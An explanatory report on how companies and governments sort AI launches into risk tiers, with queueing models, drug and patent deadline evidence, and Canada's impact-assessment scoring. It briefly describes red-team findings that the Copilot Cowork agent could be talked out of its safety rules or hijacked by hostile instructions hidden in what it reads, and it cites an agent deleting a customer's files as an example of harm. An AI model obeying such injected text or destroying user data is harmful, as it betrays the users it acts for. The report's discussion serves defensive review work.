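# Risk tiers and limited capacity in pre-launch AI safety review

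## What pre-launch review is and how many launches it must cover

In pre-launch review, people or automated systems outside the team that built a product check whether it may be released to users, and on what conditions. Companies that release AI products use it to look for safety, privacy, security and legal problems. A launch is the release of a product, feature, model or update to users, including the company's own staff. Many launches are small, such as adding a language to a chatbot or swapping a newer model into an existing assistant. A large company can make thousands of such changes a year, more than its experts can examine closely, so it has to decide which ones they spend time on.

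### What a review decides, and who decides it

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Google's 2022 account of its AI ethics reviews, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, calls refusal "non-approval". The conditions Google's reviewers set often included testing a system with people of varied backgrounds or publishing documentation of its data and model. When one team wanted to release a dataset that maps the world's land cover in near real time, the reviewers consulted two outside organizations and designed several safeguards with the team.

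Public examples of outright refusals are harder to find. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a class of restricted uses for which the company's staff may not deploy an outside AI application. Sometimes review only delays a launch. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) describes how privacy review delayed a grant programme for small businesses in Europe until staff had validated the safeguards on applicants' data.

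Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for users, went through the company's closer kind of review. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, to identify the main risks. These included users persuading the agent to ignore its safety rules and hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. The product team then tested for those risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave that approval in their first instructions. Microsoft opened the agent to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

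Who decides depends partly on how far a launch reaches. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an older one-page outline, describes four steps: intake, analysis, adjustment and decision. Reviewers weigh the scale of the likely benefits and harms, consult specialists in fields such as privacy and security, propose tests and changes, and then decide, treating earlier decisions as precedents. A council of senior executives makes decisions that might affect several products. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executives with expertise in responsible AI make the launch decision. Microsoft's team for high-impact cases includes lawyers, engineers and social scientists. At Meta, AI does a first pass in most cases and human experts check its work, according to Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, in *How AI Is Ushering in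 the Next Era of Risk Review*.

Formal review comes before launch, but teams can consult experts much earlier. Google let teams bring a model or feature to office hours with experts when they had only begun to build it. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the teams behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, went over their handling of risks with the company's experts before the first deployment and again before each release cycle. One product can therefore produce many cases. It can also face several reviews at once. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes an ethics review alongside technical safety testing and the standard privacy and security reviews.

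### The vocabulary of sorting

Few organizations give every launch the same attention. A risk tier is a category that determines how much review a launch gets. Launches in the highest tier get full review, in which experts examine them, usually with testing. A launch in a low tier may need only a completed form or an automated check.

A fast track is a route to approval with less or quicker review than the standard one. The engineers who check whether new Google services will stay up under load built fast tracks for launches that follow a common pattern. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* gives the example of launching a product in a new country.

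Each launch needs a tier before the experts have looked at it, and often the product team assigns one by filling in a questionnaire. A self-assessment is a risk classification made by the team or organization that builds or uses the system. Self-assessment saves expert time, but it relies on the judgment of people who may not know the risks well and who usually want to launch.

### Product review and frontier model review

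Companies use similar terms for two rather different jobs. Product review covers many launches, most of them changes to something that already exists, and reviewers assess what each product will do for its particular users. Google bases its requirements for an application on the intended users, the planned capabilities and the kind of output. An app for minors, for instance, may need parental supervision features.

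A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its reviewers have to consider what anyone, including an attacker, could do with it. A developer releases few of these models and may spend days or weeks testing each one. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe harm would be in three areas: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It bases these estimates on model evaluations, outside research, expert advice and experience with models it has deployed.

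Google reviews models and applications separately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a launch forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, while the "many application launches" go through launch software, central expert reviews and forums for particular kinds of application. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google tested the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, and published a report explaining why it judged the model safe to deploy. No company could do all this for every small application change, such as a new button in Gmail.

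However, the statistics combine the two jobs. Microsoft's generative AI reviews cover models and developer platforms as well as applications. A new model also leads to product launches. In 2024, Microsoft saw more cases from teams that were replacing the model in an existing application, adding images or audio, or supporting more languages.

MAI-Image-2, an image generator that Microsoft released in spring 2026, followed this path, with one model leading to several launches. Staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. They tested the model again before offering it to outside developers, and Microsoft added further safeguards to Bing Image Creator, the consumer application built on it. Reviewers examined the results at every release checkpoint.

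### The published volumes

Microsoft publishes the most detailed figures. It received just over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and handled nearly 2,500 from July 2025 through June 2026, or about ten every working day. About 30% of the later cases concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

In the same twelve months, Microsoft put more than 450 cases through Sensitive Use review, a closer examination of uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. That is roughly a quarter of the more than 1,900 submissions Microsoft has processed since 2019. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in calendar 2025.

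These numbers form only a rough funnel from 2,500 to 450 to 100. Sensitive Use review covers all kinds of AI, and in 2024 about 23% of its consultations did not focus on generative AI. Nearly 30% of the recent cases were custom systems for individual customers. The red team's figure covers a different twelve months, and one operation may serve several products that share a model. Even if every operation had served a separate case, only about one generative AI case in 25 would have had a red team operation.

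The 2,500 figure is ambiguous in another way. Microsoft describes it in one place as reviews conducted, in another as releases assessed, and in a third as cases that teams submitted for guidance. These counts could differ, because a team can submit a case and then drop the product.

Meta's numbers are much larger. Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) reports that the company reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month for privacy. Meta (2025) gave a figure of 1,400, and by August 2026 the figure in Meta's *Privacy progress update* was 1,800. That comes to 21,600 a year, or more than 80 every working day, which fits the "tens of thousands" of annual risk and compliance reviews that Protti mentioned in March 2026. Part of the rise may come from a wider definition, because Meta has folded privacy review into a broader process that also covers safety and security.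 More importantly, the figures include new ways of handling user data that involve no AI, so comparing them with Microsoft's would not show which company reviews more AI.

Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, the latest year for which a count is available. That was more than double the number in 2022. Google was then reviewing all its generative AI projects, and most of the reviews concerned moving generative models from research into products and features. The 2023 count is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in 2022 that it had done "thousands" of such reviews since 2019, because a doubling to about 500 implies only about 250 in 2022. Either Google did far more reviews in the earlier years or, more plausibly, it had changed what it counted as a review.

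Google also reports that its content red team completed over 350 exercises in 2025. This is a count of exercises, not launches, and nothing suggests that an exercise is the same size as a Microsoft red team "operation".

Google's reliability engineers defined a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, Google sometimes made up to 70 launches a week, an older figure that also appears in the conference talk *Reliable Launches at Scale* (2017). If that pace held all year, Google would make about 3,600 launches. The engineers were checking whether the servers could handle a launch, not whether an AI system was safe, and their definition leaves out releases that only employees see. A company that counts internal releases as launches will have more to review.

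These totals omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the quality of review, including the number of reviewers, the hours spent on each case, the share of launches refused and the number in each tier. Microsoft's separate count of Sensitive Use cases comes closest to a figure by tier. Without refusal rates and hours, an outsider can't tell whether 2,500 reviews were thorough examinations or mostly quick sign-offs.

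The available staff numbers mostly can't be used to calculate cases per reviewer, because not everyone counted reviews launches. Microsoft's responsible AI workforce grew from 350 to 400 in 2023, with more than half of it full-time, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). Google had over 200 people working full-time on responsible AI practices in 2022.

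The only estimate of workload is rough and relies on press reporting. Unnamed sources in a January 2024 Wired article, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, said about 30 people were on the team that carried out Google's 500 reviews. That would be about 17 reviews per person per year, or one every three weeks, on the shaky assumption that everyone on the team reviewed launches and nobody outside it helped.

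### When launches exceed capacity

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full review took one expert one working week and that an expert could complete 40 a year. Microsoft's generative AI cases would need about 62 full-time reviewers, up from about 33 for its 2024 cases, and Meta's reviews would need 540. Many real cases surely take less than a week, but some take far more work. For example, over 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers users' health questions, before Microsoft released it in May 2026.

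An organization with more launches than it can fully review can make them wait. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed a similar delay at an earlier stage, pausing part of its model training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and keeping its largest planned run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Delays are hard to sustain for ordinary products. Google found that engineers tend to sidestep a launch process they consider too burdensome, especially near a deadline, and a launch that sidesteps the process gets no review.

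It can also add reviewers. Microsoft added 50 people in 2023, an increase of about 14%. Its generative AI cases nearly doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026, so hiring at the 2023 rate would not have kept up. Microsoft also built tools and trained staff inside product groups to prepare cases, so that each case would take less of the experts' time.

A third choice is to review everything less. Google's reliability engineers had to limit the growth of their launch checklist, and at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval. Later they wanted each question to be justified, if possible, by a past launch disaster. Such trimming can remove waste, but once the waste is gone, further cuts reduce scrutiny of a medical chatbot as much as scrutiny of a new menu.

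The remaining option is to review some launches less so that others can still get a full review. This is called risk-tiering, and all the large companies have adopted some form of it. It depends on distinguishing dangerous launches from harmless ones before any expert has examined them.

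## How limited capacity affects waiting time and review quality

Risk-tiering keeps most launches away from the expert reviewers, but the rest still have to queue. They arrive unevenly, and some take far longer to review than others, so a team can build up a backlog even when it has enough staff, on average, for the work. Delays stay short while the team has plenty of spare time and grow steeply as that time runs out. A manager who wants shorter delays without hiring can send fewer launches to full review or ask reviewers to work faster. Either choice may let through a larger number of dangerous launches.

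### Why delays grow before capacity runs out

Utilization is the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which reviewers can finish them. If nine launches a week need full review and the team can complete ten, utilization is 90%.

Mathematicians call the simplest model of such a queue M/M/1. The first M means that launches arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The second means that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. The 1 stands for a single server, here a review team that handles one launch at a time. The model also assumes that the team takes launches in order of arrival and that no product team leaves the queue before its review.

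Write λ for the average number of launches that arrive each week and μ for the average number that the team can finish in a week of uninterrupted work. Utilization is then λ/μ. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from submission to decision, in weeks, is

1/(μ − λ)

This covers both the wait and the review itself. For a team that can complete 10 full reviews a week, the formula gives these results:

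| Arrivals per week | Utilization | Mean time to decision | Average number of launches waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

The last column is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time, a relationship called Little's law that holds for almost any stable queue. Going from eight launches a week to nine adds half a week to the mean time, and going from nine to 9.5 adds a full week. All of the added time is waiting, because each review still takes a tenth of a week on average, or half a working day. At 9.5 launches a week, a launch spends 95% of its two weeks waiting.

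Delays grow this way because reviewers who run out of work on a quiet Monday can't use that idle time when six launches arrive on Thursday. Suppose all the reviewers are away for a week. At eight arrivals a week, they come back to about eight extra launches, reduce the backlog by two a week and need about four weeks to catch up. At 9.5 arrivals a week, they reduce it by only half a launch a week and need about 19 weeks. If more than ten launches arrive every week, they never catch up.

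In this model, one launch in 20 also takes more than three times the mean time, which is over six weeks at 9.5 arrivals.

Few review teams match the simple model exactly. Ten reviewers who each need a week per launch can also complete ten reviews a week, but each review takes a week instead of half a day. With nine arrivals a week, the average launch waits 0.67 weeks for its review to start, compared with 0.9 in the simple model, and takes 1.67 weeks in total. With 9.5 arrivals a week, the average wait grows to 1.65 weeks, so waiting time still rises steeply near capacity.

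The average wait also depends on how much review times and the gaps between arrivals vary. At nine arrivals a week, the wait in the simple model would fall by half, to 0.45 weeks, if every review took the same time. It would rise if launches came in bunches, for example because many teams were aiming for the same product event. If the gaps between arrivals varied twice as much as the model assumes, the average wait would be about 2.25 weeks.

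The least realistic assumption is probably that nobody leaves the queue. When teams sidestep the process, as some did at Google, the queue looks shorter than it would if every team that needed review waited for it, and a manager may conclude that there are enough reviewers.

### What priority changes

A team with a backlog can take urgent launches first. Suppose three of the nine weekly launches are urgent and six are ordinary, and reviewers finish each review before starting another. Urgent launches then wait an average of 0.13 weeks for review to begin, a little over half a working day. Ordinary ones wait an average of 1.29 weeks, or more than six working days. If the team took all nine in order of arrival, the average wait would be 0.9 weeks.

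A new launch must first wait for any review already under way. The team is busy 90% of the time, and a review in progress has on average 0.1 weeks left, so this delay averages 0.09 weeks. An urgent launch then waits only for urgent launches ahead of it. Urgent launches use 30% of the team's capacity, so their mean total wait is 0.09/(1 − 0.3) weeks. An ordinary launch waits for every launch ahead of it and for any urgent launches that arrive while it is waiting, so its mean total wait is 0.09/[(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.9)] weeks.

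The average wait across all nine launches is still 0.9 weeks. Priority moves waiting from some launches to others, and it reduces the total only if the favored launches are quicker to review. It is also much less useful when many launches have it. If product teams learned to describe six of the nine as urgent, those six would wait 0.23 weeks and the other three 2.25 weeks.

### The trade-off between missed risks and delay

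The length of the queue depends mainly on how many launches the company sends to full review. Sorting launches into tiers can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of truly high-risk launches that end up in a low tier. The false alarm rate is the share of truly low-risk launches that go to full review. A company can easily lower one rate by raising the other. For example, if it sent every launch to full review, its miss rate would be zero and its false alarm rate would be 100%.

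A hypothetical firm has 50 launches a week, or 2,600 a year, of which 130 are truly high-risk. It can complete ten full reviews a week. Its product teams fill in an intake questionnaire, and the firm is choosing between a lenient version and a strict one.

| | Lenient form | Strict form |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 2% |
| False alarm rate | 8% | 15% |
| High-risk launches missed per year | 13 | about 3 |
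| High-risk launches in full review per week | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| Low-risk launches in full review per week | 3.80 | 7.13 |
| All launches in full review per week | 6.05 | 9.58 |
| Mean time to decision | about 0.25 weeks | about 2.4 weeks |

With the strict form, experts see about ten more high-risk launches a year, but the mean time to a decision rises from just over one working day to about 12. Almost all the extra work comes from false alarms. The firm has 19 low-risk launches for every high-risk one, so raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 25 full reviews a year, while lowering the miss rate by one point adds only about one. Under the strict form, roughly three-quarters of the launches in full review are low-risk, and the firm does about 18 extra reviews for each additional high-risk launch it catches.

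That tradeoff may still be worthwhile. The model counts launches but doesn't measure harm, and one of the ten launches might have injured someone. But all ten might have gone well without a full review.

Delays are much easier for a manager to see than risky launches that miss full review. Nearly 500 launches a year go through the slower queue, about 25 of them spend more than seven weeks in it, and all of the teams involved can complain immediately. A risky launch that misses full review brings no complaint until it causes visible harm, perhaps months later, and even then nobody can be sure that the review would have prevented it. Most of the launches that reviewers examine turn out to be low-risk, which seems to support the complaints about delay. Removing a question from the form would shorten the queue within weeks, probably with no immediate change in the number of known incidents.

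Government agencies face similar incentives. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the costs of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

The strict form also leaves the firm little room to grow. About 4% more launches would bring utilization to 100%, compared with about 65% more under the lenient form. If launches grew as fast as Microsoft's generative AI cases, they would exceed both limits.

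However, a little extra capacity also makes a large difference when a queue is this close to its limit. If the firm could complete 10.6 full reviews a week instead of 10, the mean time under the strict form would fall from 2.4 weeks to about one. A manager who compares only the two forms will overlook the option of adding capacity.

The firm could also increase capacity by asking its existing reviewers to work faster. At 12 reviews a week, each review would be a sixth shorter and the mean time would be about 0.4 weeks. But if the faster reviewers missed an additional 8% of the high-risk launches they reviewed, the firm would lose everything it gained by adopting the strict form. Research on drugs and patents gives some idea of how likely this is.

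### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. A law passed that year gave the agency fees from drug companies to hire more staff, and in return set deadlines. The FDA had 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments. After 1997, the standard limit fell to ten months. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed.

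Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. In a letter the same year, FDA officials disputed the finding and the data behind it. Carpenter later studied the question again with different co-authors and data covering a longer period.

Carpenter and colleagues first looked at when approvals happened. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still waiting was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before the law took effect showed no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the limit did, which is good evidence that the deadlines changed the FDA's behavior.

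They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. A drug counted as a deadline approval if the decision came in the deadline month or the month before. The analysis adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the company's earlier approvals, priority status and the number of existing drugs for the same condition. Deadline approvals had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts.

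The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. The FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. A drug still under review in the last two months may be harder to judge than one approved earlier, and might have caused more problems however long the review lasted. Carpenter and colleagues also matched deadline approvals with similar drugs approved at other times, but matching can only account for differences recorded in the data.

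Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from a rush to finish reviews before the deadline. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and made the agency hurry the final wording of drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence that drugs approved just before their deadlines were especially likely to miss this step was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of two models.

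*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 analysis used data with several clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors (other influences that could explain the pattern). After correcting the data and adding such factors, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were hardly neutral, though they probably knew the agency's records well. Their result weakens the case against deadlines but doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. Drug withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a handful of drugs could make the association appear or disappear.

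A separate analysis by other researchers also found that safety problems with new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources) were 1.9 times as frequent when approval came near a deadline. But they were less than half as frequent when the review took under 200 days. Those quick approvals may have been the easy cases. If deadlines do cause harm, it is probably because they force a decision before reviewers are ready, which doesn't have to happen in a short review.

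Regulators can also rush reviews without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. About 20% come in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This evidence does not depend on the disputed classification of approvals under the US deadlines. But it is observational, and the drugs that regulators hurry through in December may differ from the rest.

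### Patent examiners with less time

Patents offer a cleaner test of the effect of review time, because an examiner's hours for an application depend partly on the examiner's pay grade. The US Patent and Trademark Office expects examiners to work faster each time it promotes them. For a patent application in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within groups of specialists, so senior examiners do not just get the easy ones.

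Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used this arrangement to study nearly 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time per application fell by about half, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 18.6 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 68%. Excluding the effect of years on the job, the rise was 10.3 points.

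Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted and eventually drifted down again as they stayed at the same grade, perhaps because they learned to find good reasons for rejection more quickly. This timing does not fit well with the idea that examiners become more generous with age, whatever their hours.

Obviousness also made up a smaller share of rejections among senior examiners. It accounted for about 45% of rejections overall, but its share was five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than most other rejections because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. Senior examiners also contributed a smaller share of the references to earlier inventions in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they searched less.

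To check whether a higher grant rate meant lower quality, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points, or about 16%, less likely to gain approval from both foreign offices than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. This suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average, although it does not show which US patents were invalid, because the foreign offices also make mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner.

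Examiners at the top grades may instead grant more because they gain the right to sign off decisions alone, so nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which do not bring that right, although supervisors may informally relax their checks at those stages too. Obviousness rejections, the slowest work, fell in particular. This suggests a shortage of time, since an examiner who was merely careless would have less reason to cut back on the slowest work.

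Some critics reject the idea that the office grants too many patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) criticized a later paper by Frakes and Wasserman for relying on that premise, but called their conclusions about giving examiners more time "seemingly innocuous". The criticism is more about what the office should do about its grant rate than about whether examiners' time affects it.

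The pressure on patent examiners has persisted. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, describes focus groups with nearly 50 examiners. They said they put the number of applications they process ahead of the quality of the review, much as examiners had in 2016. GAO notes that the patent office employs almost 9,000 examiners, so the focus groups can't show how widespread the problem is.

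The patent office (USPTO) was also trying to shorten its queue. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) reported a backlog of more than 830,000 applications in May 2025. By April 6, 2026, the number of unexamined applications was down to 776,995, and USPTO said that it was improving quality at the same time. The smaller backlog is poor evidence for or against that claim, because the backlog would also fall if examiners looked less closely.

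### What applies to AI review

The queueing results apply to AI launches because they depend only on how cases arrive and how long reviews take. A company could replace the invented numbers above with its own. Its records should contain the arrival rate and review times, but the miss rate is much harder to find. Measuring it would require full reviews of a large random sample of low-tier launches. Under the lenient form, only about one low-tier launch in 176 is actually high-risk, so full reviews of 100 would more likely than not find none.

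The sizes of the drug and patent effects don't apply to AI safety review, because halving the time for testing a chatbot may matter more or less than halving the time for a patent search, depending on which tests reviewers drop. Without figures for review hours, outsiders can't measure the effect directly. The studies do show that experienced professionals can approve more when they have less time, which is a reason to doubt that AI companies can speed up their reviews, including the testing of frontier models, without lowering their quality.

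The effect of limited review time depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of it. A patent examiner who has not found and explained a reason to refuse must grant the patent. If an AI launch goes ahead on schedule unless someone objects, shorter reviews should likewise lead to more approvals. If reviewers instead have to explain why a launch is safe enough, a shortage of time should mainly cause delay. This second rule is safer, but it doesn't remove the pressure to approve on time. Companies can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and approvals still clustered before the agency's deadlines.

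AI reviewers may be under more pressure than FDA staff or patent examiners, who work for the government and not for the applicant. A company's reviewers work for the same company as the team that wants to launch, and often the executive who announced the date. But they can get involved while a product is still being developed, as Google's and Microsoft's experts do, and deal with some problems before the deadline is close.

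Mistakes in software are also often easier to reverse. A company can switch off an online feature within hours, so a quick check followed by close monitoring is reasonable for many small launches. But switching a feature off does little to help when the harm is immediate, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. It is also not an option after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Reviewers need enough time for both kinds of launch, even if the queue grows.

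Companies can reduce the conflict between speed and care by spreading launches out. Cohen, Gurun and Li make a similar proposal for drugs in their Cato Institute brief of the same title. They suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second review before final approval. An AI company has more control than a drug regulator because it sets its own launch dates. If it stopped scheduling dozens of launches for the same event, its reviewers would face shorter queues without extra staff or changes to the form.

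## How a questionnaire turns a launch into a risk tier

A launch first goes into an inventory. The product team then answers an intake questionnaire, and a rule or a score turns the answers into a risk tier. The tier determines which tests, documents and sign-offs the launch needs.

Organizations differ most in how they get from answers to a tier. Microsoft sends a launch to closer review if it meets any one of three criteria, while the Canadian government adds up points. A launch with one grave risk and many harmless features can end up in a high tier under the first method and a fairly low tier under the second.

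### Microsoft's route from inventory to sign-off

Microsoft recently rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI. Under the new version, a team must first "know" its technology. The team works out whether it is building a model, a platform service for developers or an application, and whether any of the product's capabilities or uses need extra risk assessment. Microsoft's inventories of models and services help, because a new product often contains components already on file. When employees deploy an AI application from another company, they record its intended uses, setting and known limitations in an internal registry. A product missing from such records may never get a tier.

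In the year to June 2026, Microsoft changed its rules for classifying generative AI releases. Employees now answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software automatically routes them to the requirements for that kind of release. Such questions might ask, for example, whether a product remembers past conversations or can act on websites. Microsoft wants to help people who are not risk experts understand what they are launching, and to match the requirements to the launch. It also added quality control to check that the resulting assessments fit. Its report does not list the questions or explain what the checks involve, so outsiders can't tell how often the routing goes wrong.

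The answers place a launch on a scale from low to high and also determine which requirements apply to it. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and products that hold open-ended personal conversations. A chatbot that remembers its users and chats with them about their lives would come under Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its developers would have to prevent it from presenting itself as human-like, discourage emotional entanglement and add stronger safeguards for young people, while the developers of a tool that sorts invoices would have none of these duties.

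Sensitive Use review, Microsoft's closer examination of high-impact cases, has its own criteria. A product qualifies if Microsoft can foresee a use or misuse that would lead to any one of these:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritizes access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that issues safety alerts in a factory
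- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that use computer vision and could limit people's right to assemble.

Because misuse counts, a team can't avoid review by saying the product is meant for a harmless use. But the criteria leave plenty to judgment, especially the words "consequential" and "significant".

They also don't mention agents, but Microsoft still gave Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Microsoft apparently treated what the product could do as a sign that one of the three harms might follow. More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar kinds of autonomy.

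Some uses are ruled out before anyone decides how much review they need. For example, an outside application can't be deployed if it involves a restricted use. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that sets the rules, defines these restricted uses and updates them from time to time.

Teams also use a Responsible AI Impact Assessment to identify risks. Microsoft asks them to consider "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that the team did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. The short intake form is for sorting the launch, while teams use the impact assessment to consider how people might actually use the system. A team building a writing assistant might answer every factual question on the form correctly and only later realize that people will ask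 the assistant about their medication.

The risk level then determines who tests the product. When Microsoft designates a product as high risk, its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, attacks the product by hand. For other products, the developers generally do this testing themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work as part of its launch readiness assessment. A high-risk product placed in a lower tier may therefore be tested only by its developers before release.

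Closer review can also change what a team tests for. Copilot Health had a Sensitive Use review because health information is so sensitive. Working with the Office of Responsible AI, the product team identified the risk that the assistant would answer without asking for missing details. A user who asks about mild calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which could change the right advice. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions in such cases. A standard test for violent or hateful content would not have caught this problem, because the answer would not look harmful.

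### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems, which make or support official decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The assessment works like an intake questionnaire, though it covers government services rather than commercial products. Its questions and scoring rule are public, and departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can examine individual answers.

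The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures a department takes to manage that risk. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* normally makes the senior official in charge of the program responsible for completing the assessment before the system goes into use.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Some questions are factual, such as who developed the system and whether it uses personal information. Others require the team to choose a rating, such as whether the decision's effect on people's health could be little or none, moderate, high or very high. The software assigns points to each answer. In a sample from its code, the Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, "Yes" is worth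 three points and "No" zero.

The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score, R, which can reach 169. The mitigation questions give a separate score, M, which can reach 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, gets a 15% deduction from its raw score. The final score is therefore

0.85R if M is at least 62, and R otherwise.

The department divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. Scores up to 25% fall in Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% in Level II (moderate impact), 51% to 75% in Level III (high impact), and anything higher in Level IV (very high impact). Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

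### Scoring an invented system

Suppose a department plans to use a model that reads applications for emergency housing benefit and recommends whether an officer should approve or refuse each one. The official page gives the maximum score for each area but not the current points for each answer, so the scores below are invented but stay within the real maximums.

| Area | Main reasons for the score | Score | Maximum |
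|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The program serves disadvantaged groups and may attract fraud | 12 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built the software | 6 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Officers would find the model's reasoning hard to explain | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision concerns social assistance | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrongful refusal could harm someone's health and be hard to reverse | 38 | 52 |
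| Data | The model uses personal information from several sources | 25 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 92 | 169 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which would put the system in Level III. On the mitigation questions, the team earns eight of the ten points for consulting people inside and outside government and 54 of the 67 for safeguards such as audit trails, an appeal process and tests for bias. The total is 62 of 77, or 80.5%, just enough for the deduction. The deduction lowers the final score to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, which moves the system down to Level II.

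With one fewer mitigation point, the team would have had 79% and the system would have stayed in Level III. In an older version of the assessment, a department earned one point for keeping a log of the times officers overruled the system. Such a log is useful, but it doesn't make a wrongful refusal less serious for the person who needs housing. The deduction is also all or nothing. Teams with 61 or fewer mitigation points get no deduction, and teams with 62 or more all get the same one. For any raw score between about 87 and 99, reaching 62 mitigation points changes a system's rating from high impact to moderate impact.

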